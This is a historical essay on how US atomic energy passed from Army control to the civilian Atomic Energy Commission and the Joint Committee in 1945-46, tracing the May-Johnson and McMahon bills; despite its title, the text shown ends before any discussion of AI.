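# The return of atomic energy from military to civilian and congressional control after 1945, and what it suggests for AI

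## Who controlled atomic energy when the war ended?

In 1946 the United States took its atomic energy program away from the Army, which had built the first atomic bombs, and gave it to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. Congress set up a committee of its own members, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to oversee the agency. Both bodies lasted into the 1970s. "Atomic energy" then meant nuclear energy, which heavy elements such as uranium release when their nuclei split. The same materials can go into a bomb or a power station, so the transfer covered both a weapon and a possible industry.

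When Japan surrendered in August 1945, neither body existed. The Army ran the whole program under powers Congress had granted for the war. Only a few senators and representatives had known what the program was for before August 6, when President Harry Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima.

### The Army's program

The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime program, run by the US Army, that built the first atomic bombs. President Franklin Roosevelt appointed a committee to study uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein wrote to him that a chain reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. Scientists did the work under civilian research agencies until 1942, when the task changed from laboratory research to building factories. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the Department of Energy, says the Army's Corps of Engineers took over because secrecy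 would be easier inside one of the armed forces and because the Corps knew how to build large plants.

In September 1942 the Army gave command of the atomic bomb project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. By the end of the war he and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion. Factories at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium for the bombs, and factories at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium for them. A laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapons. The project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its plant, payroll and labor force were comparable to those of the American automobile industry.

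A short chain of command ran from the President to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, then to the Army's Chief of Staff, General George Marshall, and then to Groves. A Top Policy Group set broad policy. According to the Department of Energy, its members were Stimson, Marshall, Vice President Henry Wallace and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Bush headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency for wartime science. These men had little time to supervise a construction program, so in September 1942 Bush, with Stimson's backing, added a Military Policy Committee to do it, with one member each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's own office. According to the encyclopedia entry *Military Policy Committee*, Stimson wanted seven or nine members, but Groves insisted on three, arguing that he could keep three people well informed.

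Civilians held top positions throughout, including Stimson and Bush, who chaired the Military Policy Committee. "Military control" in 1945 meant control by the War Department, with a general in daily command and a civilian Secretary above him. Everyone in this structure, civilian or military, answered to the President rather than to Congress.

### How Congress normally checks a program

Congress does its detailed work in standing committees, permanent panels of members that each cover one field. In 1945 each chamber had a Committee on Military Affairs, and the War Department had smooth working relations with both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a study of the later Joint Committee. Congress normally has to pass two laws for a new program. An authorization permits an agency to do something and usually sets the terms, and an appropriation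 grants the money. Each chamber has an appropriations committee that writes the spending laws, and its subcommittees question officials about how they plan to use the funds. The Senate also has to confirm the President's nominees to senior posts, so senators can examine them before they take charge. Committees can hold hearings and investigate at any stage.

These tools were weaker in 1945 than they later became. Congress was in the middle of a long study of its own organization, which ended in the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946 and the modern committee system. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress was motivated partly by wanting more power and resources relative to the President.

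Officials avoided nearly all of these checks on the Manhattan Project. No law authorized an atomic bomb. Truman told Congress in October 1945 that the general powers it had granted for waging war had been enough (Truman Library, 1945). The Senate had confirmed Stimson as Secretary of War in 1940, before the Army had any part in the bomb, and the Army itself chose Groves to run the project. A Senate attempt to investigate also failed. As a senator, Truman had led a committee that looked for waste in war spending. When the committee decided to visit the Hanford works, the War Department refused to let it in, and Stimson then persuaded Truman to drop the matter, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

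### The hidden money

Appropriation was the hardest check to avoid, because the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out only what Congress has voted. In December 1942, Bush asked that the President's estimates to Congress early the next year include at least $315 million for the project (*Present Status and Future Program*, 1942). The money arrived under other names. Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, told Stimson in a secret note on February 25, 1945 that some of it came from appropriations to the Corps of Engineers and some from a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production" (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945).

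By 1944 officials feared that Germany might be ahead, and existing funds were no longer enough. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* (2024), Catie Edmondson, a *New York Times* reporter who searched the archives for the story, describes how they got more. Stimson, Bush and Marshall met the leaders of the House in private and asked them to fund the bomb, hide the sum and limit any debate about it. Stimson made the same case to a few senators, without Marshall. One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let his own staff know where he was going. Congress then voted $800 million under the heading "expediting production". Edmondson estimates that seven or eight members knew what the money was for. She read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had questioned the item.

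A larger group knew there was a secret but not what it was. Patterson and Marshall had testified off the record to the House subcommittee on military appropriations, mentioning the project "in a general way" to explain why the sums were so large. By early 1945 the project had 120,000 people on its payroll, and members were also hearing about it from their constituents, including rumors of great waste. In February 1945 Patterson went before another House subcommittee to ask permission to move other War Department money into the "Expediting Production" fund. He told its members that the project was extremely secret and had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several of their questions, and they raised no objection.

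Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the military appropriations subcommittee, was less patient. He often turned up at military sites to look for waste, and noticed that he could not enter this one. Patterson had talked him out of a visit a year earlier. On February 24, 1945, Patterson and Groves met Engel and two colleagues in a congressional office. Patterson said that he did not know the nature of the project, but that the best-qualified scientists and companies stood behind it. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the War Department was spending public money on, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the subcommittee's report on Wednesday, so Patterson had until Tuesday night to decide. He advised Stimson to let Engel see rough costs for land, housing and roads, and to discuss with congressional leaders a tour of the two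 main sites by two senators and two representatives "of outstanding discretion". Engel and a few other representatives eventually saw Oak Ridge. Edmondson believes that Roosevelt approved the trip but died before it took place, and that Truman therefore had to approve it again.

Congress therefore kept some leverage over the project even at its most secret. Patterson made concessions because a spending bill was about to reach the floor and one angry member could have started talking in public. But Engel was using that leverage to find out whether the Army had overpaid for roads. He could not ask whether the country should build such a weapon, or who should own the plants afterward, because he did not know there was a weapon.

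### Four kinds of control

The control of atomic energy that soldiers, scientists and legislators were about to fight over included at least four powers: deciding what to make, holding the finished weapons, knowing the facts, and granting the money. Different groups could hold different powers. A civilian agency might own every factory while the Army kept the bombs, and a congressional committee might approve funds without knowing what the money was for, as most of the appropriators had just done.

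In the summer of 1945 the War Department decided what the atomic plants would make. Late in August Stimson and Marshall approved a peacetime plan for the plants, and Groves carried it out within weeks. He shut one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and put much of another on standby. At Hanford he kept all three reactors running and closed one of the two areas that separated plutonium from spent fuel. Gosling relates that Los Alamos was assigned to produce a stockpile of bombs. These were choices about how many atomic weapons the United States would have, and none needed a vote in Congress.

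The Army also had physical custody of the bombs and their parts. *Plan of Operations* (Groves, 1945) called for a technical group of civilian and military scientists from the project to assemble the first bomb on the Pacific island of Tinian, and for an Army Air Forces bomber to carry it to Japan. At first the Army also had wide discretion over the bombs' use. Under the *Memo for General Carl Spaatz*, the bombing order of July 25, 1945, air crews were to drop further bombs on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", so nobody had to ask the President again before each one.

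On August 10, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves reported to Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to drop after August 17 or 18. He recommended delaying its shipment to give the Japanese government time, according to the Marshall Foundation's *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945*. Marshall wrote on the memo that no one was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". The same day, Truman told his cabinet that he had ordered atomic bombing to stop. Wellerstein (2018), in *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)*, reads the note as the moment when Truman asserted personal control over any future use. Atomic attacks now required the President's permission, but the Army still held the bombs and their parts.

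Officials had guarded information about the bomb more closely than any other part of their control over it. Many of the project's workers learned from the radio what they had been making. Senator Elmer Thomas, one of the few whom Stimson briefed, recalled in a memoir that he had never heard the word "fission" before that meeting. The July bombing order left all release of information about the weapon to Stimson and the President. On August 12 the government published the Smyth Report, a technical account that satisfied public curiosity without revealing what officials regarded as secrets. The executive branch alone had decided what to keep secret. *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014) lists hidden budgets and minimal notice to Congress among the practices that later secret programs took from the Manhattan Project. The secrecy worked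 better against Congress than against the Soviet Union, whose agents, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had been passing on information about the project since 1942.

The only legal power Congress still had over atomic energy was control of its funding, and it had approved that funding without knowing what it was for. After Hiroshima, the War Department could hardly hide the spending in its budget again, because every member now knew what the earlier sums had bought and could ask about the next one.

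### Why peace required a law

The Army kept control of the atomic energy program when the war ended. Groves ran it until January 1, 1947, some sixteen months after the surrender, because until then there was no other agency to take it over. If Congress had done nothing, the Army would have kept the plants and the weapons for as long as they were funded.

Truman had promised a different arrangement in *Statement Announcing the Use of the Atomic Bomb on Hiroshima*, where he said he would recommend a commission to control the production and use of atomic power within the United States. His message of October 3, in the Truman Library text, gave the reasons for haste. The war powers had been adequate for a war project, but the enemy had now surrendered. Many of the people who kept the plants running were preparing to return to their old jobs, largely because they could not tell what the government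 intended. The raw materials also had to be owned or at least regulated, since anyone who obtained them might do great harm.

Truman asked Congress to put all government-owned ore deposits, stockpiles and plants under an Atomic Energy Commission, which could buy more or acquire them compulsorily. Producing or using atomic materials without the Commission's permission would be illegal. Congress would set the basic principles and the Senate would confirm the commissioners, restoring two powers that had not been exercised during the war. But Truman proposed that the Commission write its own security rules, and he said nothing about how Congress would find out what the Commission was doing.

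The plan behind the message had come from inside the wartime organization. In August 1944 the Military Policy Committee set up a small panel on postwar policy, which recommended a peacetime version of Bush's research office. In May 1945 Stimson, with Truman's approval, created the Interim Committee to serve until a permanent body replaced it. Its terms of reference, which the Nuclear Museum quotes, covered wartime controls and publicity as well as postwar research, development and controls, and the legislation to put them into effect. The committee is best known for advising that the bomb be used against Japan without warning. In July it turned to the legislation, working on a draft with two lawyers, Kenneth Royall of the War Department and William Marbury, who was in private practice, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The *Notes of the Interim Committee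 Meeting* record that the members kept to general principles and settled on the name "Commission on Atomic Energy".

Stimson chaired the committee, and Bush and Conant sat on it, so the men who had supervised the wartime project were also designing its successor. None of the eight members held a seat in Congress, though one, James Byrnes, was a former senator.

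## What would the May-Johnson bill have done, and why did it stall?

The May-Johnson bill grew out of a proposal for peacetime legislation that Bush, Conant and a colleague, Irvin Stewart, wrote in July 1944. Conant gave it to Stimson that September. In June 1945 the Interim Committee asked one of its members, Stimson's assistant George Harrison, to turn the idea into a bill, and Harrison brought in Royall and Marbury to write it.

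The two lawyers wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. They modeled the new commission on the Manhattan Project, where a small committee supervised and Groves ran daily operations. Their draft provided for nine commissioners, five civilians and four military officers. The commission could acquire property, operate plants, conduct research and regulate every form of atomic energy. Its members would serve no fixed term, and the President would have only limited power to remove them. Four advisory boards, open only to people with technical qualifications, would cover military applications, industry, research and medicine. An administrator and a deputy would manage the daily work.

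### The argument inside the Interim Committee

On July 19, 1945, three days after the first atomic test, four of the committee's eight members discussed the draft with Groves and the two men who had written it. The *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting* show that they disagreed about the four seats for officers. Bush and Conant wanted an all-civilian commission. Royall defended the seats, saying that most of the field was military and that Congress would probably act faster if the commission reflected this. Harrison thought the draft's military advisory board would protect the services well enough if the bill also let the President turn the whole field over to them in a war or threatened emergency. Groves wanted some members to have military experience, but they didn't necessarily have to represent the Army or Navy. The notes record no decision.

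Groves cared at least as much about the administrator. He wanted that official to work under general rules from the commission, without seeking its approval for individual decisions. The members also agreed to pay commissioners by the day, because they thought salaries would expose the posts to political pressure. The administrator would earn about $15,000 a year and the deputy about $12,000. In practice, the commissioners would meet from time to time while the administrator would work full time. Gosling relates that Groves also liked the idea of part-time commissioners because he thought more eminent people would take the job.

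Several members found the draft too sweeping. Conant worried about the commission's power over university research. Karl Compton, the physicist who headed the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested letting laboratories work freely on experiments that released less than a set amount of energy. The committee agreed that the bill should require the commission to define such a limit. Bush thought the censorship provisions were too broad and proposed allowing any publication that did not endanger national security. His colleagues generally agreed that the United States might lose its lead if scientists could publish too little. In October, Bush and Conant defended the bill against other scientists, though they had already raised many of the same objections in private.

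The committee was less worried about Congress's ability to track the commission's spending. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal spending for Congress, would audit the commission. But the commission could withhold detailed accounts of any spending it certified as necessary in the national interest. The committee took this arrangement from the Tennessee Valley Authority, the government's regional power and development corporation.

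The redrafting went to two lieutenants from Groves's organization, George Allan and George Duff, who had been in New York collecting material for such a law. Army lawyers therefore handled the draft both before and after the meeting. Groves and Bush were to send further comments in writing.

Once the bombing of Hiroshima ended the need to hide the work, Royall and Marbury could consult the Attorney General, the Army's chief legal officer and Bush's research office. The draft went to Truman in August for other departments to review. Only the State Department objected, because it was still trying to work out an international agreement on atomic energy. Gosling writes that the affected agencies approved the draft, but the National WWII Museum says that neither the Bureau of the Budget, which checked proposed laws for the President, nor any other agency had approved the bill before it reached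 Congress. The State Department's objection suggests that at least some departments saw the draft, though the Budget Bureau may have been left out.

### What the bill provided

Representative Andrew May of Kentucky, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in the House on October 3, 1945, the day of Truman's message to Congress. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado, a senior member of the Senate Military Affairs Committee, introduced it in the Senate.

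The bill kept the July draft's nine part-time commissioners but no longer reserved four of the seats for officers, the point that had divided the Interim Committee. A President could now appoint nine civilians, but he could also choose serving officers, because the bill exempted them from the usual bar on holding a civilian post. The bill also kept the draft's limits on his power to remove commissioners.

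The administrator and deputy were still the strongest figures in the organization, and the bill explicitly allowed both to be members of the armed forces. The National WWII Museum describes these as posts meant for civilians that military appointees could fill in certain circumstances. Critics feared that the two full-time officials would dominate the nine part-time commissioners. They also noticed that the bill required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed. This seemed an odd requirement unless the drafters expected an Army officer as administrator and a Navy officer as deputy, with each service wanting to know what the other was doing. The bill would have allowed Groves to become administrator, though it did not require it.

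Under the bill, someone who broke the commission's security rules could have gone to prison for ten years. Gosling gives the maximum fine as $100,000, while other accounts put it at $10,000. Scientists had accepted strict secrecy during the war, but the bill would have made it permanent and let the commission write the rules.

Truman's message was milder in tone. In the Truman Library text, he asked that the commission "interfere as little as possible with private research and private enterprise" and use existing institutions as much as it could. He also asked for "suitable penalties" for security breaches, but he named no bill and did not say whether military officers should serve on the commission or run it. He could therefore withdraw his support from the May-Johnson bill later without taking back anything he had told Congress.

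### Fast in the House, stuck in the Senate

May sent the bill straight to his own committee, which held a one-day hearing on October 9, six days after the bill was introduced. Bush, Conant and Groves testified in favor. They argued that the commission needed its sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic energy. The *Chicago Sun* ran a headline accusing the War Department of trying to railroad the bill through Congress.

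The bill had already stalled in the Senate. The Senate normally refers a new bill to a committee as soon as a member introduces it. The Congressional Record (1945) for October 3 lists thirteen new bills and one joint resolution, and all but one went to committees. The exception was Johnson's bill, S. 1463, which was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that it stayed with the full Senate and no committee could begin work on it.

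Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, was holding it up. For weeks he had wanted a different procedure. The Evening Post's *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945), a short report from Washington dated September 7, says he had moved to set up a joint committee of six senators and six representatives to investigate the development and control of the bomb. The report also mentions a bill from Brien McMahon, a Connecticut Democrat, to put atomic energy under federal control and ban private exploitation.

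The choice of committee mattered because committees decide which witnesses to call, which clauses to rewrite and how long to take. The two Military Affairs committees were likely to favor a bill that the War Department had drafted. Members of a new committee would have no habit of favoring the department's bills, and they would want to learn the subject before voting. Vandenberg did not get his joint committee, but on October 22 the Senate created a special committee on atomic energy, with McMahon as chairman. The Congressional Record lists both Johnson and Vandenberg as members, so Johnson, the bill's sponsor, had a seat on the committee but did not run it.

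### The scientists' revolt

The loudest opposition came from scientists at Oak Ridge and at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, where Manhattan Project physicists had built the first nuclear reactor. The most prominent critics included Leo Szilard, who had helped Einstein write his 1939 letter to Roosevelt, and Harold Urey, the chemist who discovered heavy hydrogen. According to Gosling, the scientists believed the bill was designed to keep nuclear research under military control. They had tolerated such control during the war but wanted to exchange results freely again in peacetime.

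TIME's *The Atomic Age* described the scientists as behaving like "the world's guilty men", rushing from their laboratories into politics. They met in private, wrote to members of Congress and talked to reporters. Some spoke of deliberately breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. TIME also reported "a parade of scientists" before congressional committees, objecting to the security provisions. Herbert Anderson, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, was among those who spoke out.

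The scientists also organized. According to the Nuclear Museum, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago recruited Edward Levi, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who argued that the government should not back a bill that amounted to a judgment about how best to carry out research. In November, groups from the various project sites formed the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists. It gave people who had never lobbied before a common position and an office in Washington.

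Some of the best-known physicists did not join the revolt. Gosling notes that Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and, with some misgivings, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, found the bill acceptable. All three had advised the Interim Committee as members of its scientific panel, so they had worked closely with the men behind the bill. The younger staff at Chicago and Oak Ridge knew the Army mostly as an employer that kept them from talking to colleagues in the next building. The Nuclear Museum says that the vast majority of the project's scientists opposed the bill. Still, members of Congress could find eminent physicists on both sides.

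Members of Congress had little else to guide them, because there were no precedents for a law of this kind, few members understood the physics, and the two parties had not taken sides. The armed forces had enormous prestige after winning the war, but Americans had long distrusted standing armies. A few hundred people who understood the subject could therefore have influence far out of proportion to their numbers. After a flood of their protests, the House Military Affairs Committee began to overhaul the bill it had tried to finish in a day. The House never passed the bill, although the National WWII Museum says that it "sailed through the House".

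### Why did Truman change his mind?

Late in 1945 Truman privately withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill. In Gosling's account, he did so as others' support was eroding, which suggests he was following more than leading. On December 20 McMahon introduced a rival bill, S. 1717, and on February 1, 1946 Truman wrote him a letter about it, which the White House released the next day. In the letter, Truman presented his new position as a development of his old one (Truman Library, 1946). He praised McMahon's hearings, recalled his own message of October 3, and said further study now allowed him to make more detailed recommendations.

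One explanation for the change credits the scientists. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, says that Congress, "and eventually the President", rejected the bill because it gave the military too much power, an argument that the scientists' movement pushed especially hard. This fits the order of events in the House, where the committee reopened its work only after the protests.

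The other explanation is that the White House came to see the bill as a threat to the President's own authority, with good reason given its text. Truman would have appointed the commissioners but then found it hard to remove them. Under them, an administrator with wide discretion would have run the program that had built the world's only atomic bombs. In August Truman had insisted on approving any further atomic attack himself, so he was unlikely to welcome a commission he had so little control over, whether its members were military officers or civilians.

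The evidence for the scientists' influence is more direct than the evidence for concern over presidential authority, which rests mainly on the bill's text. The same limits on the President's power to remove officials were in the bill in October, when Truman was urging Congress to act quickly, so either he had not studied them or he did not yet mind them. Still, the scientists' protest and the concern over presidential authority could both have stalled the bill. Protest turned a bill that Truman had expected to pass quietly into a public dispute, which would have given his staff time and a reason to reread it.

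Neither explanation accounts for the first delay, which came from a Senate dispute over who in Congress would have charge of atomic energy. Vandenberg had asked for a joint committee almost a month before May and Johnson introduced their bill, and the Senate left the bill on the table on its first day, before the House hearing that provoked so much anger. If the bill had gone to the Military Affairs Committee on October 3, the scientists might have organized too late. Most likely, the dispute over committees gave the scientists time to make the bill unpopular, and Truman then had little to gain by supporting it.

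### Was it really "civilian against military"?

Like McMahon's bill, the May-Johnson bill would have ended the Army's formal control of atomic energy. It would have moved the program to a new commission, all of whose members could have been civilians. Bush and Conant, the civilians who conceived the bill, had argued for that kind of commission in July. McMahon nonetheless presented the choice between the two bills as one between civilian and military control, and that description has lasted. A Department of Energy history from the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge still treats the debate as being about whether to keep atomic energy under military control or transfer it to civilians.

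The slogan was more accurate about the people who would do the daily work. The War Department had drafted the bill, Royall had wanted strong military representation, and officers could hold both full-time posts. At a meeting in July, Groves had asked for an administrator who could act without approval for each decision. The scientists could not have known this, but they guessed correctly that the administrator would hold the power. A general in that post, supervised by a part-time board, would have been in much the same position as Groves during the war. The bill did not rule this out, so whether it happened would have depended on the appointments.

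The slogan misled people by suggesting that civilian commissioners would cure the bill's other faults. A commission of nine professors and no military officers could have imposed the same secrecy rules on university laboratories, with the same prison terms. Some of the scientists understood this. TIME reported that some of them thought nationalizing atomic research would be a fatal error, an objection that applies to any government control. Levi's argument against having the law settle how research should be done applied equally to a civilian agency.

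The slogan also left out whom the commission would answer to. The drafters had tried to protect it from politics, which in a democracy means protecting it from elected officials. The President could not easily dismiss its members. Under the July plan, Congress's auditors would not see the details of spending that the commission chose to certify, and Congress would have no special means of learning what the commission kept secret under its own security rules. During the war, Groves had at least answered to a Secretary of War whom the President could replace at any time. In that respect, a civilian commission under the May-Johnson bill might have been harder for elected officials to control than the Army was.

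## How did the McMahon bill pass, and what was conceded?

On September 27, 1945, the Senate adopted without debate Vandenberg's concurrent resolution to create a joint committee with the House on atomic energy. The resolution also needed House approval, but the House never acted on it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Truman's allies in the House wanted to keep atomic energy in the standing committees, which Democrats already controlled. When the May-Johnson bill reached the Senate on October 3, several senators objected to sending it to the Military Affairs Committee. They feared the public would conclude that "atomic energy is to be used only as a war instrument".

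### A committee that could write a law

To get around the House, McMahon proposed a special committee of the Senate alone, which did not need the House's consent, and won Vandenberg's support for it in advance. The Senate agreed on October 22. McMahon was in his first year as a senator, and his earlier atomic energy bill, for a board of executive officials, had attracted little notice. Senators who favored the May-Johnson bill argued that the chair should be chosen by seniority, which would have ruled him out, but they lost.

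The Senate also argued about the committee's size, rejecting a proposal for eighteen members and settling on eleven. Vandenberg wanted a small group because he thought a large one would scatter responsibility. He also expected the executive branch and the military to trust a small group more readily with secrets. The majority leader, Alben Barkley, wanted members drawn from the standing committees that might claim jurisdiction over atomic energy, such as Foreign Relations and Naval Affairs.

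Unlike most temporary committees, this one could send a bill to the Senate floor as well as study a question and report on it. The Senate could therefore pass an atomic energy law without going through its Military Affairs Committee. In the House, May's committee approved the May-Johnson bill in November, but Truman withdrew his support for it shortly afterward.

### Who wrote S. 1717?

McMahon's committee opened its hearings on November 27, 1945. Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* describes daily sessions until December 20, when McMahon introduced S. 1717. The bill provided for five full-time commissioners whom the President could dismiss, with no exemption allowing serving military officers to take the posts. It also put atomic weapons in civilian custody.

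Accounts differ on who drafted the McMahon bill. Y-12's *United States Atomic Energy Commission formed* names McMahon as the principal author. Others credit the Senate Military Affairs Committee, which is hard to believe, since McMahon and Vandenberg had just created a special committee that bypassed it. Atomic Insights' *How did an oil shale investor hamstring his atomic energy competition*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, calls the lawyer Byron Miller one of the people most responsible for writing the law. AIP's archive entry *Byron S. Miller papers, 1941-1946* gives this some support because it lists drafts of the legislation among his papers, though other people may have written them.

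Scientists also helped McMahon with his original proposal, according to the Nuclear Museum, and The President and the Bomb describes the bill's first version as representing the views of the Manhattan Project scientists. McMahon knew little about atomic energy when he became chair, so he is unlikely to have written such a technical bill alone. Most likely, Miller and others did much of the drafting with advice from scientists, and McMahon decided what to sponsor.

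### What Truman asked for

Hearings on the new bill began in January 1946. Truman's February 1 letter to McMahon (Truman Library, 1946) set out five requirements that were far more specific than anything in his October message.

The first was a full-time commission made up "exclusively of civilians", though former officers could serve. Truman preferred three commissioners because larger groups had proved unwieldy. The second was that the government had to be the only owner and producer of fissionable materials, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and private patents in that field had to end. Truman accepted that a government monopoly had disadvantages but thought them small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own these materials.

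His third requirement would let companies hold patents on devices that used atomic energy, but they would have to license them to anyone at royalties the government regulated. Fourth, the law had to guarantee independent research, and controls on information could not "stifle scientific progress". Fifth, the commission had to be able to carry out any international agreement at once, including one that provided for inspections or limits on production.

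The letter gave the armed forces no role in the new commission. Like Truman's October message, it also did not specify how Congress would supervise the commission.

### The spy case

The debate changed two weeks after the White House released the letter, when news broke on February 16 that Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected. The Canadian authorities arrested 22 people, and members of Congress began to fear that Soviet spies were systematically stealing atomic secrets. McMahon called a closed session of his committee and summoned J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, along with Groves and Byrnes, who was now Secretary of State. Groves said that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had given the Soviets secrets from the wartime project.

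The case was weak evidence for military control, since the information had leaked while the Army ran the program. But the senators were considering a bill that would allow more openness, and Groves was already complaining that its security provisions were too weak. After February the more conservative members could cite a recent case.

They used it to rewrite the bill's provisions on information. In December, the bill's opening section had called for "the free dissemination of basic scientific information" and for "maximum liberality" with related technical information. A later section repeated that basic scientific information "may be freely disseminated". Y-12 reports that Congress dropped that section entirely, while other accounts describe a change of title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Either way, the revised bill reversed the December bill's presumption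 that science was open. It created Restricted Data, a class of atomic information that was secret unless the government released it, no matter who had produced it.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to Gouzenko. Y-12 attributes the tightening to growing suspicion that the Soviet Union meant to build its own atomic weapons, and that suspicion would have existed without a defector. The case probably sped up a change that was already under way.

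This was a serious loss for the scientists, who had attacked the May-Johnson bill for its secrecy as well as for the role it gave the military. That bill would have let the commission write its own security rules, so a liberal commission could have written liberal ones. The revised McMahon bill put the rules in the statute, and civilian commissioners would have to enforce them. Truman's fourth requirement had also fared badly, though he did not withdraw his support over it.

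### Vandenberg's amendment

According to Atomic Archive, Groves also disliked the bill's small role for the military, its full-time commissioners and its plan to take the bombs out of military custody. He persuaded Vandenberg to offer an amendment creating what the Nuclear Museum calls a "military liaison board", attached to the Commission.

The amended bill provided for a Military Liaison Committee, which the Commission had to keep informed. The committee could make recommendations and appeal against the Commission's decisions, but it had no final authority over them. If the Commission had needed the committee's approval for its decisions, the Army would have regained much of its power.

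Vandenberg's amendment gave the armed forces a legal right to know what the Commission was doing and a way to object. Access to information was the only one of Groves's wartime powers that they were now sure of keeping. McMahon kept his all-civilian commission and, on paper, civilian custody of the weapons. The amendment also protected the bill politically, because Vandenberg was among the best-known Republicans in the Senate, and anyone who accused the bill of shutting out the military now had to explain why his amendment was inadequate.

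That spring the committee also gave the commissioners staggered five-year terms and provided for an advisory panel of outside scientists. The revised bill included a permanent joint committee of Congress, a stronger version of Vandenberg's idea from the previous September. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee's report presented the joint committee mainly as a way to keep Congress "fully acquainted at all times" with the Commission's work. The report also said the joint committee could help the appropriators.

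McMahon's committee unanimously backed the bill and sent it to the full Senate on April 19 (McMahon, 1946, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717*). Johnson, the Senate sponsor of the May-Johnson bill, sat on the committee, so he had evidently stopped fighting for that bill.

The Senate added two minor amendments and passed the bill by voice vote on June 1, after what TIME described as little more than two hours of debate. Vandenberg called the bill "a formula against world devastation". Senators mostly discussed patents and commercial uses and said little about the joint committee. But in a long explanation of the bill that he put into the record, McMahon argued that Congress needed "the means of watching over" the Commission, so that it could change the agency's powers when circumstances changed.

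### The House fights back

In the House, the bill went to May's Military Affairs Committee, which had approved the rival May-Johnson bill in November. The committee held hearings from June 11 to 26, and May reported the bill to the House on July 10, with minority views attached (May, 1946, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1946, report to accompany S. 1717*). The Rules Committee, which decides when and how the House debates a bill, cleared it three days later. Members expected to take it up on July 17 (Congressional Record, 1946).

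Many of the objections concerned the Commission itself rather than the military's role. Members complained that the Commission would control the technology and its patents so tightly that private companies could not benefit from it. Several doubted that the Commission could keep the country's secrets. Clare Boothe Luce, a Connecticut Republican, said many of her colleagues were torn between dislike of the "vast dictatorial domestic powers" of the five commissioners and fear of what might happen without the bill.

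The Senate had already tightened the bill's information section, but opponents still charged that it would give away the secret of the bomb. Helen Gahagan Douglas, who sponsored the bill in the House, replied that the American lead in weapons could only be temporary, but that the bill could preserve the country's lead in research.

The Senate's text had allowed the United States to share information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations. Charles Elston, an Ohio Republican, said this amounted to promising industrial secrets to foreigners in advance. The House struck the provision by 99 votes to 94, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946), a Washington dispatch dated July 19. Fewer than half of the House's 435 members voted, so slightly different attendance could have changed the result.

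The House also voted to require a military representative on the Commission. This contradicted the principle of civilian control on which McMahon had built his campaign, and it went further than the May-Johnson bill, which had allowed officers to serve as commissioners but had not required any.

Supporters of the May-Johnson approach then moved to send the bill back to May's committee, saying it needed "further study". Congress was close to adjourning, so this would probably have killed the bill for the year. The House rejected the motion and passed the bill on July 20.

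Most accounts give the House vote as 265 to 79, while the Congressional Research Service gives 256 to 79. Someone probably transposed two digits. Either way, the majority was more than three to one, but it is poor evidence of support for McMahon's original plan, because members were voting on a bill that included a military commissioner and the other House amendments.

### What the conference removed

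A conference committee of members from both chambers worked out a single text from the House and Senate versions of the bill. TIME reported that the Senate's members, led by Vandenberg, insisted on an all-civilian commission and that the House backed down. Vandenberg had earlier carried Groves's amendment, which gave the armed forces a liaison role, but he refused to give them a seat on the commission.

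Eugene Millikin, a Colorado Republican, was a determined advocate of the Senate's restrictive patent section. According to a 1948 article by Miller, quoted in Atomic Insights, he spoke in favor of it to the conference for ninety minutes. He had studied the House's objections and concluded that only the Senate version would protect secrecy and serve the public in a field built entirely with taxpayers' money. Atomic Insights suggests he may have had a commercial motive, describing him as an investor in oil shale, which might have competed with atomic power. Miller's article doesn't support this, but Miller had worked for the bill and was not a neutral judge of someone who helped save it.

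The final text, printed in NSA's *New Laws*, barred patents on inventions useful only for producing fissionable material or for making atomic weapons. It also revoked existing patents of this kind, with compensation for their owners. Truman had asked for much the same in February. A July 26 news story, Papers Past's *United States Action*, reported that the government would have a virtual monopoly on patents in the atomic field.

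The conference also removed most of the House's other substantive amendments. One of the House's negotiators complained that "the House had never been given a chance", according to an official history that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Still, the House accepted the result by voice vote on July 26, and the Senate approved it the same day without debate. By then the House could no longer amend the bill, and rejecting it would have left the country without an atomic energy law.

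Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. A photograph held by the Truman Library (1946) shows Edwin Johnson, McMahon and Millikin standing behind him. Truman got the government monopoly and the full-time civilian commissioners he wanted, though there would be five commissioners instead of three. Congress added the military liaison and the joint committee.

### The agreements Congress had not seen

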